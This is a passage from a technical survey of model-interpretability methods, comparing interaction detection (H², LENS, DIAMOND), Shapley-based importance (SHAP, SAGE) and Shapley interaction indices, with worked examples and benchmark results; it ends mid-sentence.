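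*midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) uses a different decomposition. It fits a sum of main effects and pair terms to the model's predictions at the observed rows by least squares, so it needs no artificial rows. The share of variance left unexplained measures how much the model depends on more complex terms. In the running example, main effects alone leave a share of 0.2 unexplained, and adding pair terms reduces it to zero. When features are strongly correlated, several decompositions may fit equally well, and the method chooses the one with the smallest terms.

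### Rankings with and without the denominator

Gao and Sun measured how much the denominator matters on twelve functions with known interactions, using 32 random data sets of 10,000 rows per function. They used recall at 15, the share of truly interacting pairs that rank in a score's top 15.

| Score | Model | Recall at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Δ (no denominator) | Boosted trees | 0.88 |
| Tree-based SHAP interaction values | Boosted trees | 0.87 |
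| H² | Boosted trees | 0.48 |
| Δ (no denominator) | Neural network | 0.95 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Neural network | 0.67 |

The rows for boosted trees all use the same fitted models, so the difference between 0.48 and 0.88 comes from the denominator. Among the false pairs in the top 15 of H², 88% joined two irrelevant features. When Gao and Sun compared true pairs with false pairs from the same model, Δ ordered 99.4% of the comparisons correctly, and H² reversed only 7.5% of those correct orderings. But false pairs far outnumber true ones. In a run with ten true pairs out of 435, a 7.5% reversal rate would place about 30 false pairs above a typical true pair, enough to push it out of the top 15.

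These are Gao and Sun's own results, and they applied H² to all pairs without first screening out unimportant features. The comparison therefore tests ranking every pair by H², not Friedman and Popescu's full procedure.

### LENS: keeping interactions that replicate

A better ranking still does not show where to stop. Gao and Sun's method, LENS, uses a second model trained on separate data to decide which pairs to keep:

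1. Split the rows into a discovery part, a confirmation part and an evaluation part.
2. Train one model on the discovery part and another on the confirmation part, with the same learning algorithm.
3. For each pair, calculate the joint surface of the discovery model on a grid and subtract the main effects. This leaves a residual table r_D, whose mean square is Δ.
4. Use the evaluation rows to calculate the corresponding table r_C of the confirmation model.
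5. Calculate the share of the first pattern that the second model reproduces:

θ = Σ r_D·r_C / Σ r_D²

Both sums run over the cells of the grid, weighted by how common each feature value is. If the tables are identical, θ is 1. If the second table does not resemble the first, θ is near 0, even if the second model has an equally strong interaction of a different shape.

The reproduced strength is θ times the square root of Δ. LENS keeps a pair if its reproduced strength is significantly greater than a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. The significance test corrects for the number of pairs.

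The 2% threshold is there because two models can share an error. Suppose the true function is a·x1 + b·x2 and both features are −1 or 1. A tree that splits on x1 and then splits on x2 only where x1 = 1 returns

a·x1 + (b/2)·x2 + (b/2)·x1·x2

Trees of this shape will reproduce the false interaction on any sample, so replication alone would not reveal it. A boosted model can correct most of the error with more trees, and what remains usually falls below the threshold. When Gao and Sun removed the threshold, their neural networks produced false pairs in every run on purely additive data.

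LENS was compared with DIAMOND, which adds knockoffs to the data. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features that imitate their joint distribution but have no link to the outcome, so the number of detected interactions that involve them indicates how many false pairs to expect. On the ten functions used to test Neural Interaction Detection, LENS with boosted trees recovered 91% of the material interactions and returned no false pairs. DIAMOND recovered 45%, and 7% of the pairs it returned were false.

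"Material" means a strength of at least 2% of the function's standard deviation, the same percentage as LENS's threshold. Only 64 of the 104 true pairs qualify. Over all 104, the figures are 62% and 31%, so LENS keeps its advantage but misses more than a third of the pairs. Most of the weak pairs come from the benchmark splitting higher-order terms into pairs, and missing those seems a minor fault. Independent researchers would still need to repeat the comparison, since Gao and Sun designed LENS, chose the settings and ran the competing methods.

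### Two insurance interactions

Gao and Sun also applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs. In the first of five random splits, the strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the confirmation model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the confirmation model reproduced only 3% of its pattern.

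Most of the first interaction comes from new cars of one brand, coded B12. They had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. Both models learned this difference. For the second interaction, each model learned its own corrections for new cars in each region, sometimes from only several hundred cars. The corrections were about equally large in both models but mostly differed on which regions were riskier. A ranking based on either model alone would have included this pair in its top five.

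Averages over the five splits show that strength and replication can differ widely:

| Pair | Rank by strength | Share reproduced | Splits in which LENS keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age, brand | 1.0 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Driver age, bonus-malus level | 2.2 | 0.62 | 5 |
| Vehicle age, region | 4.6 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Bonus-malus level, region | 5.4 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Bonus-malus level, brand | 8.6 | 0.65 | 4 |
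| Brand, fuel type | 20.0 | 0.99 | 5 |

The bonus-malus level reflects a driver's claims history. LENS kept 12 of the 36 pairs on average, and adding these to an additive model achieved 90% of the improvement from adding all 36.

Richman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about bonus-malus level and region in the same data. When they added each pair separately to an additive model, this pair gave the second-largest improvement in loss on held-out policies, behind bonus-malus level and brand, yet LENS kept it in only one split. Richman and colleagues trained on 610,206 policies, more than three times as many as each of Gao and Sun's models, so the interaction may be real but too hard to learn reliably from a third of the data. When they calculated H² for another fitted model, similar pairs stood out, but in a different order.

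Replication does not solve the problem of correlated features. In one simulation, Gao and Sun gave two interacting features noisy copies with a correlation of 0.9. In 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees, LENS returned the true pair and two false pairs involving the copies, because both models had used the copies in the same way. In 56 of 60 runs with neural networks, it returned only the true pair. Like H², LENS works from averaged surfaces, so it would also miss every pair in x1·x2·x3.

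## Shapley-based importance: SHAP and SAGE

In the running example, the spread of a partial dependence curve misses the joint effect of x2 and x3, and LOCO counts it twice. The Shapley value divides a joint effect among the features that produce it, so the shares add up to the whole effect.

### Dividing a payoff among players

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. A value function v gives the payoff that each possible group of players would earn on its own. If the players join one at a time, each adds some amount to the payoff, and this amount may depend on who is already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders. With M players, it is

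φ(i) = Σ [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

To explain a prediction with Shapley values, one treats the features as players in a game and the prediction as the payoff. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with two features. A model puts a patient's risk of a disease at 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and at 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the value of a set of known symptoms is the average risk among patients who share them, which is 40 for either symptom alone and 80 for both.

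| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough first | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, an equal split was the most common answer.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the full group of players minus the value of the empty group. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who would add the same amount to every group. Under the dummy axiom, a player who never adds anything gets zero. Under linearity, if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of their shares in the other two.

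### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which stands for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP is a local score. Its value function is the expected prediction given the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

In the running example, learning x1 moves the expected prediction by 2·x1, whatever else is known. Learning x2 or x3 before the other changes nothing, because the one still unknown averages to zero. Whichever of the two is learned second adds x2·x3. Each is learned after the other in half of all orders, so the SHAP values are 2·x1, x2·x3/2 and x2·x3/2. At the point (1, 2, 3) they are 2, 3 and 3, which add up to the prediction of 8.

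Lundberg and Lee argue for these values with a different set of properties. The most useful is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every subset as before. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* finds their uniqueness claim false as stated but shows how to correct it.

The Saabas method, an older score for trees, is not consistent. It credits each split on the patient's path through the tree with the change in the average prediction. If the first tree splits on fever and then on cough, the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so cough gets 40. If a second model adds 10 points of risk for a cough and its tree splits on cough first, the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90. Cough then gets only 25, although it matters more than in the first model. Its SHAP value, however, rises from 30 to 35.

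### Sampling, regression and trees

The formula requires the value of every subset of features, and 30 features have over a billion subsets. Exact calculation is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so analysts usually estimate the values. A simple sampling method has four steps:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random row of the data.
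2. Replace the row's values one at a time, in that order, with the values at the point of interest.
3. After each replacement, credit the change in the prediction to the feature just replaced.
4. Repeat many times and average the credits.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression instead. It looks for scores whose sum over each subset S comes as close as possible to v(S), with squared errors weighted by

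(M − 1) / [C(M, s)·s·(M − s)]

where s is the size of the subset and C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the scores must match those two exactly. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

At (1, 2, 3) in the running example, all six remaining subsets have equal weight. The scores 2, 3 and 3 fit the subsets {x1} and {x2, x3} exactly and miss the other four by 3 each. No other scores that add up to 8 fit better. Lundberg and Lee report that the regression needs fewer model evaluations than sampling to reach similar accuracy.

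Tree SHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, computes SHAP values for decision trees in polynomial time. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the feature's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows. It records what fraction of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf, so it doesn't have to go through the tree again for every subset. For T trees with L leaves, depth D and M features, this reduces the running time from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D². Explaining one prediction took 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

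Tree SHAP is exact only for the value function that the branch weights define, which can differ from the true conditional expectation. Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, and 90% of those with one symptom have the other. The average risk is then 36, and the average among patients who cough is 72. If the tree splits on fever first, Tree SHAP gives the correct average of 72 when only the fever is known. When only the cough is known, it weights both fever branches equally and gives 40 instead of 72. By hand calculation, for a patient with both symptoms, fever then gets 38 and cough gets 6, while the true conditional averages would give each symptom 22. A tree that splits on cough first makes the same predictions but reverses the two scores.

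### From local values to a global score

Lundberg and colleagues average each feature's absolute SHAP values over the whole data set to get a global score. In the running example, |2·x1| averages 1.60 and |x2·x3|/2 averages 0.32, so the global scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 1.60, 0.32 and 0.32.

This average measures how far a feature moves the output, whether or not this makes the predictions more accurate, because the calculation doesn't use the outcomes. Suppose the model has fitted noise and adds 0.5·x4 to its prediction, where x4 is another independent standard normal feature, unrelated to the outcome. The score of x4 is 0.40, higher than that of x2 or x3, although the extra term raises the mean squared error by 0.25.

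Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which divides accuracy instead of output. Its value function is the drop in expected loss when the model knows the features in S instead of predicting its overall average:

v_f(S) = E[loss of the average prediction] − E[loss of the prediction given X_S]

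If the model is the true function and the loss is squared error, this is the explained variance defined earlier, and SAGE equals the Shapley target of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. For any other model, SAGE describes that model. With the extra term, the two global scores are:

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| SAGE | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

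By linearity, a feature's SAGE value is also the average, over all rows, of its Shapley values for the loss on each row. Calculating each row's values accurately before averaging wastes computation, because the errors in single rows mostly cancel. Covert and colleagues instead sample directly from the whole data set, which took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations in their tests. They also estimate the standard error of each score and stop sampling when the largest standard error is a small share, such as 1%, of the range of the scores.

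Because SAGE uses the outcomes, it can help find corrupted data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the test data for a bank marketing model, the month's SAGE value dropped sharply.

Their evidence that SAGE ranks features better than older scores is less convincing. On five data sets, they retrained models on several thousand random subsets of features and compared each model's loss with the summed scores of its features. SAGE had the highest correlation on three data sets, but it never beat permutation importance by more than about 0.003. LOCO did worst, with a correlation of −0.45 on images of handwritten digits, where removing a single pixel hardly changes a network's loss.

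### Marginal or conditional withholding

Both SHAP and SAGE need the model's prediction when some features are unknown. Conditional withholding draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. Marginal withholding draws them from their distribution in the whole data set. The two are equivalent if the features are independent.

Adding the proxy Q to the running example again shows the difference. Q has a correlation of 0.9 with x2, and the model does not use it. The local values below are for the point (1, 2, 3) with Q = 2, and all values were calculated by hand.

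| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, marginal | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| SHAP, conditional | 2 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| SAGE, marginal | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 4 | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

With marginal withholding, Q never changes a prediction, so its score is zero. With conditional withholding, Q gets credit only in the order x3, Q, x2, because it then stands in for x2. The score of x3 also rises because it can now combine with either x2 or Q.

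Marginal withholding has the advantage of describing the function itself. It gives an unused input a score of zero, as an auditor checking whether a formula uses that input would expect. But it evaluates the model on artificial rows, as ordinary permutation does. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a data set with two features and their product as a third. In almost every artificial row, the third feature is no longer the product of the other two. The paper also cites Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave fairly on artificial ones, so that Kernel SHAP made them look fair.

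Conditional withholding avoids impossible rows. Covert and colleagues also prove that, among all predictions based only on the known features, the conditional average is closest to the full model in squared error. Marginal withholding may therefore exaggerate how much predictions worsen without a feature. Crediting unused features can also be desirable. If a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, conditional withholding can give race a score even though the model's formula does not use race.

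Conditional scores require a model of how every subset of features depends on every other, which is hard to estimate. The scores also depend on which columns the analyst lists. If Q were an exact copy of x2, conditional SAGE would give x2 and Q 1/6 each and x3 2/3. Without the copy, x2 and x3 get 1/2 each, so listing the same information twice lowers its total share from 1/2 to 1/3. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore reach different results.

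The earlier dispute about Shapley credit for proxies concerns the conditional version. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6. Conditional SAGE gave the other feature a score clearly above zero.

Users may not know whether their scores are based on conditional or marginal distributions. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, but Kernel SHAP assumes independent features and samples from the marginal distribution. Covert and colleagues do the same in their sampling algorithm for SAGE, and call it an approximation that they would like to see replaced. When features are correlated, marginal sampling estimates a different quantity from the conditional definition, however many samples the analyst draws.

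### What the axioms justify

Kumar and colleagues question whether the axioms make Shapley values the right measure of importance. Shapley values are the unique solution only if linearity is one of the axioms, and game theorists have described linearity as mathematically convenient rather than obviously fair. Without it, one could divide the total equally among all features that are not dummies and still satisfy the other three axioms. At (1, 2, 3), x1, x2 and x3 would each get 8/3.

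Linearity has a natural meaning for some models. A random forest averages its trees, so its SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values. Linearity also rules out the equal division, which would be useless for a linear model. But Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values are just as uninformative for products of features. If f is the product of d independent features with mean zero, every feature gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value. In the running example with x2 = 0.1 and x3 = 10, both features get 0.5, even though raising x2 by one unit adds 10 to the prediction and raising x3 by one unit adds 0.1.

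An equal split is a defensible way to divide credit, because neither factor contributes anything without the other, but it doesn't help the user choose which feature to change. The axioms define how to divide a total fairly, and the user still has to decide whether the problem requires such a division.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose current values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the others take. In one of their examples, with three binary features, the output is x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only minimal set that guarantees it is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant. Yet if all eight inputs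 are equally likely, the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8, so the irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value.

An irrelevant feature can also rank first. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that such misleading rankings occur for arbitrarily many Boolean functions.

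A smaller function shows how this happens. It outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 2 if x2 = 1 and −2 if x2 = 0. At (1, 1), x2 is irrelevant because x1 alone guarantees the output of 1. With all inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.5. Learning x1 first raises the average to 1, and x2 then adds nothing. Learning x2 first raises it to 1.5, and x1 then lowers it to 1. The two contributions of x1 cancel, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 0 even though it is the only relevant feature, while x2 gets 0.5.

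The features are independent in this example, so switching between marginal and conditional withholding would not help. The scores differ from logical relevance because Shapley values also count what x2 does when x1 is unknown. This is a reason not to read a Shapley value of zero as irrelevance or a high value as relevance, but it is hardly a reason to reject Shapley values for other purposes. Logical relevance is also limited, because it ignores how likely each input is, and in a regression model with continuous features, almost every feature would be relevant to almost every prediction.

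Another response keeps Shapley's formula but changes the game it is applied to. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes value functions under which a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also suggests alternative games. One simple game gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the small function above, x1 would get 1 and x2 would get 0. These scores may be too slow to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a Shapley score that respects relevance is unlikely to have a polynomial-time algorithm for the Boolean circuits they study, although ordinary Shapley values do.

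### The impossibility theorem

Many users want to know how a small change in a feature would affect the output. Kumar and colleagues warn against using Shapley values to answer this. For example, the function 2 − (x − 1)² reaches its maximum at x = 1, so increasing x from there would lower the output. But if x is standard normal, the Shapley value at that point is 2, which might suggest that increasing x would raise the output.

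Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this warning into a theorem. They fix an example x, a feature j, a radius δ and a baseline distribution, which supplies the values for withheld features. They also fix two candidate behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", each a specific curve for the output while feature j stays within δ of its current value. The theorem has four conditions:

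1. The attribution method is complete. For every model in the class, every baseline and every example, the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score equals the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
3. Feature j can take every value in some open interval that contains all values within δ of the current one. The baseline gives positive probability to the part of this interval that lies more than δ away.
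4. The model class is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours, it contains every function that follows the behaviour while feature j is within δ, whatever the other features are, and is continuous and piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere.

Under these conditions, any rule that chooses between the two behaviours from the scores at x alone does no better than a coin toss, because its sensitivity and specificity sum to at most 1. Each rate is the worst case over all models in the class that show the corresponding behaviour.

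The linear term of the running example shows why. If we replace 2·x1 with 2·x1 − a·x1² for some number a, then at x1 = 1 the squared term equals its own average over the data, so it drops out of the score, and x1 gets 2 for every a. But the slope there is 2 − 2·a, which is 2 for a = 0 and −4 for a = 3. Completeness ties the score to the average over the whole baseline, so changes to the model far from the example can offset any change near it. A feature can also score zero even though changing it would change the prediction. At x2 = 0 and x3 = 3 in the original function, x2 gets zero, although raising it by one unit raises the prediction by 3.

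Bilodeau and colleagues name SHAP and integrated gradients as methods that are complete and linear. For SHAP, this holds with marginal withholding. Conditional SHAP is not linear when features are correlated, since it would still give credit to Q in a model that returns only x2 and does not use Q. With independent features the two versions agree, so conditional withholding does not avoid their impossibility result in general.

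The fourth condition excludes linear models, for which SHAP gives the right direction once one accounts for the feature's distance from its mean. ReLU networks of reasonable size can satisfy this condition. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP fails on a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with an average-case result. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline on which xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, the SHAP score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

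They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 examples per data set, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose and whether it moved much. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted both outcomes hardly better than guessing. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images. These experiments test simple cutoffs on the scores, which is how many people use them. They do not rule out that an analyst who knows more about the model could learn more from the scores.

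The theorem limits only rules that rely on the scores. Someone who can run the model can change the features and measure the effect on the output directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and models whose output changes no faster than their inputs, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of the models whose output moves by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with how many features are changed together, but a few may be enough for a single feature.

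## Shapley-based interaction scores

In the example of the patient with a fever and a cough, SHAP gave each symptom 30 points of risk. It would give the same scores if each symptom added 30 points regardless of the other. Shapley-based interaction scores distinguish these cases by reporting the joint part of the effect separately.

### The second difference

All of these scores are built from one expression. For two features i and j and a set S of other features, it is

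v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)

where v is the same value function as in SHAP, the expected prediction when the model knows only the listed features. The expression compares what i adds when j is known with what i adds when j is unknown. It is zero if knowing j makes no difference.

For the patient with both symptoms, the values were 20 with nothing known, 40 with either symptom known and 80 with both. The second difference is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. A positive value indicates synergy, because each symptom adds more once the other is known. If either symptom alone is enough for a risk of 80, the average risk is 60 and the second difference is 80 − 80 − 80 + 60 = −20. This indicates redundancy, because the second symptom adds nothing once the first is known.

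These readings assume that both features raise the output. If both lower it, a positive second difference means their effects overlap. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) reports this pattern in a random forest for Boston house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the main effects were negative but most of the influential pairs had positive interactions. Comparing the sign of an interaction with the signs of the main effects is therefore safer than reading it alone.

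The sign also changes from one data point to another. In the running example f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, the second difference for x2 and x3 is x2·x3, whether or not x1 is known. It is 6 at the point (1, 2, 3) and −6 at (1, 2, −3). For any term c·xᵢ·xⱼ with independent features, the second difference is c times the product of the two features' deviations from their means. A term with a negative coefficient can therefore produce a positive interaction (Oh, 2026, *How do features act in an individual prediction?*). For a global score, the analyst should average absolute values, because the signed values for x2 and x3 average to zero.

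### The Shapley interaction index and SHAP interaction values

With more than two features, the second difference can depend on which other features are known. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average over all these cases. Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999 and gave it an axiomatic basis. For a pair among M features, it is

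I(i,j) = Σ [|S|!·(M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!] · [v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. The weights come from random orders, as they do for the Shapley value. Imagine that i and j are tied together and enter as one player. The index is the average second difference at the moment they enter. With three features, the third comes before the tied pair in half of the orders, so the two possible second differences have a weight of 1/2 each.

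Lundberg and colleagues turned the index into SHAP interaction values, which form a symmetric matrix for each prediction. Half of I(i,j) goes into the cell for i and j and the other half into the cell for j and i. The diagonal cell of a feature is its main effect, which is its SHAP value minus the other cells in its row. At (1, 2, 3), the running example gives:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
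| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The cells add up to the prediction of 8. The main effects of x2 and x3 are zero, as in the functional ANOVA decomposition, whereas Integrated Hessians puts 1.5 on the diagonal for each.

Separating main effects from interactions also makes plots easier to read. In a plot of SHAP values against systolic blood pressure, patients with the same blood pressure can have quite different SHAP values. When Lundberg and colleagues removed the interactions, the remaining main effect showed very little vertical scatter. Much of what they had removed was an interaction with age.

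The interactions depend on how v handles unknown features. In the additive model x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation r, marginal withholding gives an interaction of zero. With conditional withholding, knowing x1 also changes the expected value of x2, and the second difference becomes −r·(x1 + x2). For r = 0.9 and x1 = x2 = 1, it is −1.8, although the model contains no interaction. The negative value reflects the information the two features share, which is a property of the data rather than the function.

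Interaction scores also depend on which model output the analyst explains. In *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove that a standard survival model whose effects are additive on the log-risk scale has interactions when the analyst explains the survival probability.

### Three ways to stop at pairs

The pair indices alone do not sum to a useful quantity. The ordinary Shapley values already sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so adding the pair indices to them would make the total too high or too low. An analyst who wants main effects and pair scores that sum to the right total must decide how to assign the interactions among three or more features.

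Many interaction indices satisfy the pairwise versions of the axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value. Researchers have added different requirements to these axioms, which lead to different scores.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) defines n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group of features that receives a score. Groups of size n get their Shapley interaction index, and the scores of smaller groups are corrected so that all the scores sum to the prediction. For n = 2, these are the SHAP interaction values, except that each pair gets one score instead of two halves in separate matrix cells.

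The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues instead requires main effects to exclude larger interactions. When only single features and pairs are scored, the main effect of feature i is v(i) − v(∅), the amount it adds when no other feature is known. The score for a pair i and j is their second difference at the set of features that come before both, averaged over random orders of all features.

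*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) adds pair scores to the regression behind Kernel SHAP and keeps its weights, so the fitted values must still exactly equal the true values for the empty and full feature sets.

The indices differ on a three-way AND, whose value is 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. The second difference of any pair is 0 without the third feature and 1 with it.

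- For Shapley–Taylor, the third feature comes before both members of the pair in one third of all orders, so each pair scores 1/3. A feature alone achieves nothing, so each main effect is 0.
- For n-Shapley values, the two second differences have equal weight, so each pair scores 1/2. The Shapley value of each feature is 1/3. Subtracting half of each of its two pair scores leaves a main effect of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.
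- For Faith-Shap, symmetry leaves one main effect m and one pair score p, with 3·m + 3·p = 1. A single feature has a true value of 0 and a fitted value of m. Two features also have a true value of 0, and their fitted value is 2·m + p = m + 1/3. All six of these subsets have equal weight, so the best fit minimises m² + (m + 1/3)². The solution is m = −1/6 and p = 1/2.

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree here, but not for a four-way AND:

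| Index | Pair, three-way AND | Main effect | Pair, four-way AND | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| n-Shapley (n = 2) | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |

For each function, the scores in every row sum to 1. Some main effects are negative, even though no feature ever lowers the output, because they offset pair scores whose total is too large. For the three-way AND, the pair scores total 3/2.

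Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this kind of result. They consider the model x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3 with features that are 0 or 1, and expect main effects of 1 and pair scores of c/3. Shapley–Taylor returns exactly that. The main effects that belong to the Shapley interaction index are 1 − c/6, which is negative for c above 6. (Their paper prints 1 − c/3, but its own definition gives 1 − c/6.)

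Tsai and colleagues answer with a different example, in which 11 people work on a task. A person working alone earns nothing. A larger group earns 1 unit per member, minus 0.1 for each pair of members who might not cooperate. One would expect individual effects near 1 and pair effects near −0.1.

| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| n-Shapley (n = 2) | 0.5 | 0 |
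| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 |

Shapley–Taylor even gives the pair effect the wrong sign, because its main effects depend only on what a person earns alone and it assigns everything else to the pairs.

Each paper uses an example that suits its own index, so neither example is strong evidence for which index is better. Shapley–Taylor seems the better choice if main effects should measure what a feature does by itself. With marginal withholding, its main effects equal those of the functional ANOVA decomposition. Faith-Shap makes more sense if the scores should predict what the model would do with only some of the features. Users who already report SHAP values may prefer n-Shapley values, because splitting each pair score equally between its two features recovers the SHAP values.

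The choice among the three indices matters only if the model has interactions among three or more features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three recover the terms of any additive model whose interactions involve at most n features. With marginal withholding, this holds even if the features are correlated. In the running example, all three give 2 to x1, 6 to the pair x2 and x3, and zero to everything else. Raising n to 3 makes the indices agree on the three-way AND as well. The triple gets 1, and in the n-Shapley values the pair scores become 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and the main effects −1/6 + 1/6 = 0.

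Strong disagreement between the indices is thus a sign that pairwise interactions are not enough to describe the model. Such models may be common. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest that predicts income relied on interactions of very high order. Someone explaining such a model can list interactions among larger groups of features, but the list soon becomes too long to read.

Scoring only pairs can also hide an interaction completely. In a majority vote among three features, the output is 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. The second difference of a pair is 1 if the third feature is absent, because both members of the pair are then needed. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if the third feature is present, because either member is then enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these two values, so it is zero for every pair. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3, because it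 puts twice as much weight on the case without the third feature.

### The cost of model calls

As with Shapley values, calculating the scores exactly for an arbitrary model requires v for every subset of features. An analyst can instead estimate them by averaging second differences over random feature orders, but each second difference requires four values of v, and there are many pairs. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) estimates the processor time needed to reach a low sampling error on a kidney disease data set with 333 features, which form 55,278 pairs. Ordinary SHAP values would have taken almost 2 days, and interaction values over 3 years.

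Dhamdhere and colleagues first use an attribution method to pick a few influential features, then calculate interactions only among those. In movie reviews, this was enough to find that a negation such as "won't be disappointed" acts through an interaction, which made up 78% of the total change in the sentiment score. The shortcut can miss a feature whose main effect and interactions cancel, because its attribution is then close to zero.

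### Exact scores for trees

Exact calculation is much faster for trees. One method runs Tree SHAP twice for each feature j, once with j always known and once with j never known. The Shapley interaction index of i and j is the Shapley value of i in the first run minus its value in the second, so these runs give the index for every pair of features.

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, which needs only one pass through the tree and also handles groups of three or more. It treats a tree as a sum over its leaves. If no feature is known, a leaf contributes its value times the shares of training rows that the splits send towards it. Call this contribution R. Learning a feature multiplies R by a factor q. If the feature's value leads away from the leaf, q is 0. Otherwise q is 1 divided by that feature's share, which removes the share from the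 product. The second difference for one leaf is then

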